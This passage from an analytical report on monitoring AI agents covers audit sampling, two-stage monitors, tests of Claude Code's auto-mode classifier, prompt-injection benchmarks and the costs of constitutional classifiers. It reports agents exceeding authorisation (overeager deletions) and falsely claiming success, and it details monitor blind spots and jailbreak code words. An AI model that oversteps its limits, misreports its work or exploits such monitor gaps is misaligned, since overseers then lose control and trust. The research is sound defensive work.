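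Detecting rare failures takes far larger samples. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that *n* random reviews include no harmful action is 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 reviews. At five minutes each, those reviews take 2,500 hours. This estimate is for a sample of all actions. A better monitor misses fewer harmful actions, so finding one of its misses takes more reviews. Setting B leaves three harmful actions among about 99,900 unflagged ones, so a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 100,000 reviews.

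If harmful actions cluster in a few runs, reading whole runs is less likely to catch them than reading the same number of scattered actions. An auditor who reads 150 runs of 200 actions covers 30,000 actions. But if the ten harmful actions a day all fall in one run out of 500, the auditor has only about a 26% chance of reading any such run.

Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where engineers coped with growing traffic by logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. At the same rate, a reviewing team here would read 100 actions a day, which is about eight hours' work, and would find a harmful one every 100 days on average. Sampling at that rate can show what agents mostly do, but it can't be the main defence against rare harm.

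An operator who knows where harm is likely needs far fewer reviews. If all ten harmful actions fall among the 2,000 a day that move money, one in 200 of those is harmful, and about 600 random reviews of them give a 95% chance of seeing one. But the operator may be wrong about where the harm is, and reviewing some actions at random can reveal harm elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits* lets auditors pick cases by importance or warning signs, but recommends choosing some at random, either overall or within each part of the organisation, so that trends are meaningful.

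Logs can also lack the cases that matter. A new version of an agent may often use a tool that the old version rarely used, and no sample of old logs will show the results. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes using part of the audit budget for extra runs that reach such situations. The basic design assumes that the auditor already knows how the environment responds and how often each version reaches each situation, but an operator would have to estimate both.

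### Why averages hide rare failures

Many operators watch an average, such as the share of tasks an agent completes correctly. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system with 87% mean accuracy that handles routine work well but fails unpredictably on the complex cases where the risk lies. Suppose 95% of its tasks are routine, with 90% accuracy, and the other 5% are complex, with 30% accuracy. If it then began to fail every complex task, the average would fall only from 87% to 85.5%, which operators might mistake for ordinary weekly variation.

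The average counts every task equally, so it mostly reflects the common types. Reporting complex tasks separately would show accuracy dropping from 30% to zero. Boston and colleagues also track how much results vary, because a system with a good average and a wide spread may be failing badly on a few cases.

They then sort findings by severity. In 220 runs of a simulated audit system, their monitors produced 10,210 marginal findings and 243 critical ones. Fixed rules sent only the critical findings, about one in 43, to people. But the monitors could not tell runs with deliberately planted task errors from clean ones, because faults in how the system's parts fitted together obscured the effects of the planted errors. Someone could therefore have read all 243 critical findings without learning which documents contained those errors.

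### Which steps to check

Teams also have to ration automated checks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) calculates a monitor's cost from the amount of text it reads and writes. If a monitor rereads the whole trajectory at every step, the amount it reads grows with the square of the run's length. In a run of 200 equally long steps, it reads 20,100 steps' worth of text, compared with 200 for a monitor that reads each step once. Checking the whole trajectory at every tenth step cuts the total to 2,100, but a harmful action may then go unchecked for up to nine steps.

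Instead of checking at fixed intervals, the operator can use a signal that takes little compute to choose when to check. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) does this for coding agents with a gate that, at each step, either runs the agent's proposed action or uses extra compute to compare it with alternatives. The verification rate is the share of steps at which the gate triggers this comparison. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), selective checks on airline customer-service tasks improved an agent built on GPT-4.1 more than making it revise its actions indiscriminately. But being selective doesn't always help. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, asking it to check again brought the same gain as selective checks.

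In a two-stage monitor, both stages have to catch a harmful action, so their recalls multiply, just as recall and catch rate do. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) paired a lightweight statistical monitor with a language-model judge. The original analysis assumed the judge would catch 90% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of healthy cases. When Dubey measured a real judge on 161 prompts, it caught 55% and wrongly flagged 5%. With those rates, the share of detection the pair recovered fell from 82% to 43%.

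The two checks also missed different kinds of failure. The judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted content, while the cheap monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases. If the judge can overrule the cheap monitor, most of those cases get through. For failures like these, the operator would do better to send some of the cheap monitor's alerts straight to a person.

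When several agents pass work to one another, an early error can spread. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses which outputs to audit with a fixed number of auditor calls. It maps which outputs depend on which, and gives each output a weight equal to the number of rounds since its agent's last audit multiplied by the number of outputs it could affect, counting itself. The scheduler repeatedly picks the audit that removes the most unchecked weight from everything downstream. If the auditor finds a problem, the system rolls back to the last audit that passed and reruns only the work after it.

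On a set of coordination tasks, attacks cut the agents' average score from 0.82 to 0.44, and *BRA-Audit* restored it to 0.82. PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, reached 0.84, but *BRA-Audit* used 17% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Its token use was still about twice what the agents used when nobody attacked or audited them.

The method treats an output as trustworthy once it passes an audit, so an error the auditor misses carries into later steps. The weights also don't account for what an output does, so even a large payment gets the lowest priority if no later step depends on it. The exception is the final result, which the method always audits. This makes sense for puzzles where only the final answer matters, but a bank would need to add the cost of each action to the weights.

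In *AgentSoV*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) borrow a method that factory engineers use to decide where to put a limited number of sensors along a production line. They model how an error at one stage affects the outputs of later stages, then choose the few outputs that best reveal where the error began. Their model assumes that effects are linear and that random noise follows a bell curve. Both assumptions seem doubtful for some agent failures. For example, one wrong digit in an account number barely changes the text but can send the payment to a stranger.

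Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, asks when to pay for checks if the failure rate may rise at any time. The monitor sees every input for free but has to pay to find out whether the output was right. Cao proves that if a rule decides when to check only from the results of its earlier checks, its worst-case delay in noticing a rise is at least

(log *A*) / *h* + 1 / *b*

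leaving out smaller terms. Here *b* is the share of cases checked in normal times, *A* is larger when the operator tolerates fewer false alarms, and *h* measures how far the new failure rate is above the acceptable one. The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if someone checks every case. The second is the wait for the next check, when the rise comes just after the last one.

Suppose the acceptable failure rate is 5%, the actual rate rises to 20%, *A* is 10,000 and the operator checks 1% of cases. The evidence takes about 66 cases and the wait is about 100. The smaller terms could matter at this scale. Halving the budget to 0.5% of cases would increase the wait to about 200.

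If whatever raises the failure rate also changes the inputs, the operator can start checking everything as soon as the inputs look unusual. Cao shows that this removes the second term when the inputs follow a particular bell-curve model. But unusual inputs are often harmless. Cao tested a model built for California on census data from Washington, DC and South Dakota, where the inputs had shifted by similarly large amounts. Its error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC but rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An operator can therefore use the inputs to decide when to check, but not whether to raise the alarm. Under this rule, a harmless shift can also lead the operator to check almost everything. If the checks are human reviews, a new group of honest customers could suddenly fill the queue.

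### Stakes, reversibility and powers

None of these methods decides which harms matter most. For that, an operator can turn to Partnership on AI's three criteria for heavier monitoring, which come with examples:

| | Monitor more heavily | Monitor more lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive personal or financial data; affects someone's health or safety; can alter critical code | Schedules meetings; summarises content; writes bios or websites |
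| Reversibility | Makes payments; deletes or overwrites data; sends messages | Works in a test environment; uses outside services that may allow reversal |
| Powers ("affordances") | Chooses and combines its own tools; remembers across sessions | Uses fixed tools and workflows; keeps no memory between sessions |

Each criterion corresponds to part of the calculation. Stakes determine how much harm a missed failure does, and reversibility determines how much of that harm a late review can still prevent or undo. An agent with wider powers can fail in more ways, so the operator knows less about how often it fails and what share of its failures the monitor catches.

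A team with limited time can rank alerts by multiplying the probability that each alert is real by the loss a review could still prevent, then dividing by the minutes the review takes. For example, a 0.1% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $50, while a 5% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $25. If both reviews take five minutes, the reviewer should open the first alert, although it is 50 times less likely to be real. If the $50,000 has already been paid out and can't be recovered, the second alert should come first.

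The criteria work better for single actions than for whole agents. A scheduling agent counts as low-stakes, but it sends messages, which the same framework lists as irreversible. An agent that writes websites also counts as low-stakes, although a false claim on a company's website could create legal liability, which the framework lists as high-stakes. Partnership on AI does not say how to weigh one criterion against another. Even so, a rough ranking by risk would be better than the practice Srikumar and Nguyen describe, in which companies decide what to monitor based on their engineering budgets.

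### Restricting agents instead of watching them

Some people object that this effort would be better spent on restricting what agents can do. A tool that refuses every payment above a limit has no review queue and isn't affected by fatigue. Besanson argues that checks during a run should mostly be fast, fixed rules of this kind, because a check that calls another language model roughly doubles the time per step and is as unpredictable as the agent. In a simulated purchasing task, Besanson's design let through no violations of its strict rules.

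But those rules were exact by design. When Besanson made them noisy or let enforcement sometimes fail, violations grew with the error. Srikumar and Nguyen's reply to the objection, that a rule does nothing about a failure nobody foresaw, also applies here.

That reply is too strong for restrictions that forbid everything except a short list of actions, because they also block actions nobody thought of. It is much more convincing for harm an agent can do with the tools it needs. For example, a support agent has to read customer records and send emails, and it can leak the records by email without exceeding either permission. Monitors depend on foresight too, since they tend to catch fewer failures of kinds their designers never saw.

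Restrictions can also make the remaining monitoring cheaper. If a company caps refunds at $500, a wrong refund that could have cost $50,000 now costs at most $500. With that cap, setting B costs less than setting A and needs about a tenth of the review time. But an agent could still issue a hundred $500 refunds to the same customer, so the company needs to either limit the total as well or use a monitor that follows the whole run.

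## Tests of automated monitors: what they catch, miss and wrongly flag

The error rates in settings A and B were invented, but Anthropic has published measured ones for auto mode, a monitor it released in March 2026 for its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks the user before running a command or changing a file, and users approve almost all of these requests. In auto mode, a language model takes the user's place and allows or blocks actions before they happen. Researchers outside the company have since tested the same monitor on harder cases and found much higher error rates.

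### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that many actions skip the classifier that checks the agent's actions. Claude Code can read and search files freely, because doing so changes nothing, and it can do whatever the user's narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python script, because they would let the most damaging commands through unchecked. The agent can also write and edit files inside the project folder, since developers can review those edits through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

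The classifier is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous. It also removes tool results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in a web page or file. The classifier therefore lacks facts the agent has. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

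When Anthropic added the agent's explanations and tool results to the input, the classifier got worse at catching dangerous actions. When the classifier saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The check has two stages. The first gives only a yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. When the second stage blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person has to step in.

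### Anthropic's own results

Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work and misses on two sets of dangerous actions:

| Test set | Error | After stage one | After both stages |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

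An action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old code branches, and it also tried to delete branches on the shared server.

Stage two can remove false alarms, but it can't recover a miss. On the 10,000 real calls, it cut the number of blocks from about 850 to about 40. On the 52 overeager actions, it raised the number of misses from three or four to nine. (No whole number of cases out of 52 gives 6.6%, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

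Adding stage two is a good trade at most base rates. The odds that an action is dangerous rise 11-fold if stage one blocks it and about 200-fold if both stages do. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, adding stage two raises the share of blocked actions that are dangerous from 0.1% to 2%. At that rate, for every 100,000 actions, it removes about 8,100 false alarms and lets through about one more dangerous action. Stage two is worth having unless one miss does more harm than about 7,800 false alarms.

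A false alarm in auto mode usually leads to one retry, which is much less of a burden than five minutes of a reviewer's time, so some misses could do more harm than 7,800 false alarms. But stage one alone would block about 17 actions in a harmless run of 200 checked actions, which is close to the limit at which a person has to take over. Users would again have to deal with the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the same run would have fewer than one false alarm on average.

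The 17% miss rate is much less certain than the 0.4% figure. It comes from nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set is small because Anthropic could only collect dangerous actions that an agent had attempted in a real session and that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and they may also be harder for a classifier to spot. Anthropic also used these cases to tune stage one and choose the classifier's inputs, so the miss rate would probably be somewhat higher on new cases.

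In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Consent matters less when an agent sends a password to an unknown website, which may be why the classifier missed fewer of the synthetic leaks.

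Anthropic calls auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all permission requests, and arguably a step back for those who check every request carefully.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which it was easy to act on the wrong target. The requests were to cancel jobs on a computing cluster, delete old code branches, delete stored files or restart services. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel a stale job for ticket 4812, but the cluster also has similar jobs that belong to other tickets or people. A fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised, based on the ticket, the owner and the environment.

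The researchers ran the agent in isolated containers with mock command-line tools, where it attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 unsafe actions, a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%), and blocked 22 of the 111 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 19.8%.

In other words, auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe actions and 20% of the safe ones. Over the whole test, a block gave no information about whether an action was safe, which puts the monitor on the diagonal of the ROC graph, where guessing would put it. The results for each kind of task are less uniform:

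| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 (47%) | 6 of 57 (11%) |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 (23%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 (7%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 (25%) | 13 of 40 (33%) |

On job cancellations, the monitor was over four times as likely to block an unsafe action as a safe one. Most of the misses were deletions of stored files, and most of the false alarms were restarts. When auto mode blocked a command to restart several services, the agent retried them one at a time, so a single misjudgement could add several false alarms to the count.

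Ji and colleagues also ran the same requests with no permission checks. The agent completed 38 tasks safely (29.7%) without the checks and 42 (32.8%) in auto mode. They credit the classifier with the improvement on restarts, where safe completions rose by five. But the classifier correctly blocked only one unsafe action in that group, and the agent attempted each request only once, so chance could easily account for much of the difference.

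### Why the two tests disagree

Sampling error can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%, since the two intervals are far apart. Part of the explanation is that the classifier never received 93 of the 253 actions. These were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. The agent often couldn't find the command it needed, so it edited the file that listed the jobs or stored objects instead. Fifty-one of the 93 edits were unsafe, and each counted as a miss.

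Without the unchecked edits, the classifier still missed 64 of 91 unsafe actions (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). The edits therefore account for only 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two tests. They may also matter less outside the test, because removing a line from a local file wouldn't normally cancel a job on a real cluster. But many companies configure their servers through files in a project folder, where an unchecked edit could take effect before anyone reviews it.

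Ambiguity probably explains more, because the right and wrong targets in the stress test often differed by only a few characters. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, which protects it from planted instructions but can hide facts it would have needed here, such as who owned a job. In Anthropic's real cases, which came from ordinary work, the command itself was often conspicuous, such as one that overwrote shared history.

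Vague wording seems to affect the miss rate less than the similarity of the targets does. Ji and colleagues varied how precisely the user phrased each request. The monitor's miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit commands and 87.8% for the vaguest, but it did not rise steadily between them. The miss rate was higher when a request named one target (94.4%) than when it covered a wide range (77.6%). Much of that difference comes from the mix of tasks, but the researchers suspect that the classifier also treats large batches as risky instead of checking whether the user authorised each target.

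The classifier was stricter in environments that resembled live production systems. It blocked 25% of unsafe actions there, compared with 12% in low-risk environments, but also 35% of safe actions, compared with 9%. A lower threshold for blocking would have had the same effect.

The labels also differ. Anthropic counted an action as dangerous because someone had objected to it, whereas Ji and colleagues counted any action on an unauthorised target, whether or not a user would have minded. They had a language model, Claude Opus, apply this rule, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. If 12% of all the labels were wrong, about 30 actions would be mislabelled. Even if all 30 were harmless actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 76%. Mistakes in applying the rule therefore explain little of the gap, though the choice of rule could explain more.

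The false-alarm rate is similarly uncertain, because Anthropic does not say whether its 10,000 calls included file reads and other actions that skip the classifier. If they did, the rate among the actions the classifier checked was higher than 0.4%.

Ji and colleagues caution that their miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's and does not apply to ordinary traffic. They tested one model on four artificial kinds of task, with auto mode as it was in April 2026. Anthropic's figures are the better guide for a developer whose agent writes code in a private project, while the stress test is closer to what agents do for a team that lets them tidy up shared servers.

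Some commands cause harm that their text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two tasks in which auto mode allowed the command that the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced a source file with a comment, and in the other, a database update also deleted three tables. Neither the request nor the tool call mentioned these effects, so the classifier had almost no evidence of them. The paper proposes running a command in a sandbox and giving the approver a short report of what changed. This report was enough for the approver to block both commands. Two chosen examples can't show how often such misses happen, but they show a kind of miss that a better threshold would not fix.

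### Retesting after improvements

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later round of testing with Apollo Research, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding runs. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks, and Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Across the seen and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

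This test used unseen attacks, so it is better evidence than a retest on familiar ones, where Anthropic might have fixed only the examples it was given. Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. As signal detection theory predicts, better information can reduce misses without adding false alarms. But Anthropic doesn't report the false-alarm rate before and after the change, so some of the improvement may have come from stricter blocking.

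Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic. In a separate study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%, depending on the cases and the version. To compare two monitors, an operator needs to run both on the same cases and count both misses and false alarms. The published rates give little evidence of how often a monitor would miss an agent that tries to avoid detection.

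A test's result can also depend more on the agent than on the monitor. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to try to hijack coding agents with planted instructions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode, so the monitor had almost nothing to prevent. The same attacks succeeded 19% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's automatic review. This monitor's effect is easier to see because the agent was hijacked more often without it. OpenAI has since updated the monitor.

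### Agents that wrongly report success

Blocking dangerous commands doesn't help when an agent fails quietly. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied "false success", in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way when the database contains none. Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents built on eight families of language model. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of those they claimed to have succeeded.

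Advani trained a small detector on the words and word pairs in each run. When it flagged 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. He also asked five language models to judge whether the agent had completed the task. The best judge found 13% of the false successes when it flagged 10% of runs. Judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the work was done, and giving them the full task specification didn't help.

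The gap between 72% and 13% somewhat overstates how much worse the judge is. The published figures imply that about 7% of the runs in the detector's test were false successes, compared with about 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes.

Recall and the false-alarm rate don't depend on this mix, so they allow a fairer comparison. The published figures imply that the detector caught 72% of false successes with a false-alarm rate of about 5%, while the judge caught 13% with a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The detector also had the larger area under the ROC curve, at 0.83 compared with 0.64.

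Advani identified false successes partly by searching the agent's last message for phrases such as "successfully", so there is some risk that the detector learned to look for the same phrases. But when he trained it without the last message, the area under the curve fell only from 0.934 to 0.924 on an easier version of the test, so earlier parts of the run evidently also contained signs of false success.

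A detector that relies on vocabulary doesn't transfer well to new kinds of work. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its area under the curve fell to about 0.67. A simpler detector reached 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field, but the original one got worse with the same examples. The five models tested as judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have replaced, so current judges may perform better.

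Advani recommends using the detector to choose runs for people to review, and checking the actual state of the system when the stakes are high. For a refund, that would mean looking for the refund in the payment records. Such a check doesn't depend on how convincing the agent sounds, but someone has to build one for each type of task.

### Rules that fire on harmless work

Fixed rules can also produce many false alarms, particularly when the log omits facts the rules depend on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that check a run against rules written in formal logic, such as "no deletion without an earlier approval". The five general rules covered deleting things, switching off protections, making payments, sending data out and changing devices or settings.

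The researchers applied these rules to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. At least one rule fired in 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. Rules also fired in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

The main fault was that the recordings contain no approvals, so a rule that requires one fires on every action of the relevant type. In the banking tasks, rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs, because both involved payments. An alert in these tasks multiplies the odds of an attack by only about 1.2. In the travel tasks, which involved few payments, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%. A bank whose logs record who approved each payment might get far fewer false alarms from the same rules.

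Small programming errors also affected the results. The researchers matched tools to rules by searching for words in the tools' names, and the search at first counted the "ack" in some Slack tools' names as an approval. Before they fixed this and a similar mistake, they measured detection at 61.6% and false alarms at 31.7%.

Kekatos and colleagues say that a monitor with a 29.3% false-alarm rate is unsuitable for blocking actions and would be better used to select runs for people to review. Even this could be too much work, since an operator with 1,000 harmless runs a day would have to review about 290 of them. The researchers replayed finished runs, so they could not measure how many tasks blocking would have ruined, or whether an agent would have found another way after a block.

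Better rules can avoid false alarms if the people who write them know exactly what makes an action unsafe. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, studied changes that occur between an agent planning an action and carrying it out. Suppose an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed validation. The release is still safe if someone adds an audit note to the record, but not if the data fails a second validation.

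In scripted database tests, a guard that reacted to any change in the system blocked the pending action after every harmless change, and one that reacted only to changes in the relevant record blocked it after 80% of them. A third guard, which checked the safety conditions directly, blocked no actions after harmless changes and stopped every unsafe action that its conditions covered. However, it missed all five hazards that its conditions did not cover. The first two guards require less foresight from their designers because they stop an action whenever something they watch changes. The percentages depend on the scripted changes, so a real database would give different ones.

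### Whether acting on an alarm helps

Even a correct alarm may come too late. In the AgentDojo runs, Kekatos and colleagues found that a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52% of successful attacks and only at that call in another 18%. A monitor that can pause the call before it runs could stop the attacks in both groups, but one that alerts a person while the agent continues would often be too late for the second group.

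*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether acting on alarms improves the outcome, using simulated robot arms controlled by AI models. The researchers saved the state of each run at regular points, then returned to those points many times and had the robot either carry on or make a fixed recovery movement first. In total, they simulated 128,340 continuations. They also calculated the cost of stopping and starting again.

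The value of an alarm depended on how the robot could respond. By a cautious estimate, 14 of the 66 failures in one set of runs included a point where the robot had at least an even chance of success if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a recovery movement. In other conditions, the movement made recovery less likely.

For stopping and starting again, the researchers derived the highest false-alarm rate at which a monitor is still worth using. In simplified form, it is

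*f*\* = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *d* × *S* / *F*

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures that the monitor catches, *S* is the average saving from stopping a failing run early, and *F* is the cost of stopping a good run. Later alarms reduce *S* because less of the run is left to save. If 14% of runs fail and *S* is one-fifth of *F*, a monitor that catches every failure breaks even when it wrongly stops about 3.3% of good runs.

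Even a detector that recognised every failure at once would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate stayed below a measured limit of 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, raised the cost of each completed task by about 8% of the cost of a reset. Under the main conditions, the real monitors did better on standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared costs instead, none of 15 comparisons showed that acting on the alarms was better than never intervening.

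Monitors can still be useful for agents that handle money. Every failed run in the robot study ran out of time, so a missed failure wasted at most 220 steps. The formula gives a very different result for the operator with one harmful action in 10,000. If a miss costs $50,000 and a false alarm costs $5, a monitor with 90% recall is better than no monitor as long as its false-alarm rate is below about 90% and reviewers still recognise the real alerts. If a miss costs $500, the limit falls to 0.9%, which is why setting A, with a rate of 1%, cost slightly more than having no monitor. An operator can also raise the limit by reducing the cost of false alarms, as auto mode does when it lets a blocked agent try another way.

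## What automated monitoring costs in computing, delay and money

The comparison of settings A and B left out the cost of running the monitor, which Partnership on AI says can be comparable to the cost of running the agent. Published figures for the added computing cost range from about 1% to 100% of the guarded model's bill, and much of that variation comes from how the operator designs the checks.

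### What goes into the bill

A monitor that calls a language model costs money for every token it reads or writes. A company that rents the model calculates the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by the price per token, while a developer that runs its own models measures computing time or counts arithmetic operations. Either can divide the result by the agent's inference cost (the cost of running the agent's own model) to get the overhead as a percentage.

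That percentage depends on the agent's bill as much as on the monitor's. A monitor that costs 10 cents a run adds 5% to an agent that uses $2 of computing per run, but 100% to one that uses 10 cents. If the operator moves the $2 agent to a model at half the price, the overhead doubles to 10% even though the monitor still costs 10 cents. Both bills grow with the number of clients, so the percentage stays the same, although Srikumar and Nguyen warn that an overhead of more than 20% quickly compounds at a bank that onboards thousands of clients a day.

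Agents can cost a lot to run. Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months on Claude Code, according to a Forbes report that Rhodes cites. One company's total doesn't show the price per task, so the $2 a run in these examples is only an assumption.

Delay matters when the agent has to wait for a check. Engineers often report the 95th percentile, the delay that only 5% of checks exceed, because an average hides occasional long waits. The 95th percentile can hide them too. If 2% of actions go to a slow check that takes 20 seconds, the 95th percentile for a single action doesn't change, but a run of 200 checked actions will include about four slow checks, which add about 80 seconds in total.

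The cost of storage depends on how the software writes its logs. Each call to a language model includes the run's history so far, so software that saves every call in full saves the early steps many times. Suppose a run has 200 steps that each add 10 kilobytes of text, and a company makes 10,000 runs a day, keeps logs for a year and pays 2 cents per gigabyte per month for storage. Saving each step once takes 2 megabytes per run, and a year's logs cost about $150 a month to store. Saving every call in full takes 201 megabytes per run and raises the cost to about $14,700 a month.

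The agents would cost about $600,000 a month, and even the wasteful log adds only 2.4% to that. Srikumar and Nguyen's warning that full logging becomes impractical is therefore more convincing for processing the data than for storing it. Making the logs searchable and protecting the personal data in them could cost much more than the disk space.

Engineering is mostly a fixed cost, which overhead figures usually leave out. If building and maintaining a monitor takes $300,000 of staff time a year, a company with 10,000 runs a day pays about 8 cents a run, or 4% of what the agent costs. A company with 10,000 runs a year pays $30 a run, or 15 times what the agent costs.

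### The cost of two stages

For a two-stage monitor, write *c*₁ for the cost of the cheap first check, *c*₂ for the cost of the expensive second one, and *e* for the share of cases that the first check escalates. The average cost per case is

*C* = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

If the first check uses 1% as much compute as the agent's inference, the second uses 20%, and 5% of cases go to the second, the two checks together use 1% + 5% × 20% = 2%. That is a tenth of the compute needed to run the second check on every case.

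The saving depends on how well the first stage separates harmful cases from harmless ones. If it separates them badly, the operator has to lower the threshold to keep catching the harmful ones, which sends more harmless cases to the second stage. The table assumes, as before, that scores follow a bell curve, and that the first stage must catch 95% of harmful cases. Because harm is rare, the share of cases sent to the second stage is almost the same as the first stage's false-alarm rate.

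| First stage's area under the ROC curve | Cases escalated | Total cost | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 5% | 2% | 90% |
| 0.88 | 50% | 11% | 45% |
| 0.50 (guessing) | 95% | 20% | none |

Even with an area under the curve of 0.88, the first stage sends half of all cases to the expensive check. The operator could raise the threshold so that only 5% of cases are escalated, which would keep the cost at 2%, but the first stage would then miss half of the harmful cases.

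An expensive first stage also wastes money. If it costs 10% as much as the agent's inference instead of 1%, the total is 11% even when only 5% of cases go further. Costs can also rise after launch. If unfamiliar tools raised the first stage's false-alarm rate from 19% to 66%, as they did for Abbasi and colleagues' detector, the total with a 1% first stage would rise from 4.8% to 14.2%, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

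### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed cost figures for its constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of what Anthropic's models may and may not help with. Because the classifiers check conversations, they are better evidence about the cost of monitoring than about how well monitors catch an agent's mistakes.

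*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a first version with two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it, so that it could stop a harmful answer partway without making every user wait for a complete reply. Together they added 23.7% to inference costs and cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. An earlier prototype had also resisted attacks well, but according to Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it refused too many harmless requests and took a lot of computing to run.

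Attackers learned to make the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the reply looked harmless on its own. For the next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the prompt. This took 50% more computing, because a larger model now had to read the replies.

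The researchers then added a cheaper first stage, which cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second stage costs 1 unit, the formula gives a total of 1/3 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage makes up 77% of that total, which matches the share the researchers report. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the earlier single classifier, but a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut the cost threefold by itself. The two-stage design therefore reduced the cost less than twofold, because its first stage was still expensive.

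In the final version, the first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal calculations and adds almost no computation. It escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the formula gives about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the previous 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues also report an eightfold reduction. The second stage accounts for nearly all of the remaining computation, so if a new kind of traffic doubled the share escalated, the total would roughly double.

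The table compares the four systems in the later paper. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions in the test.

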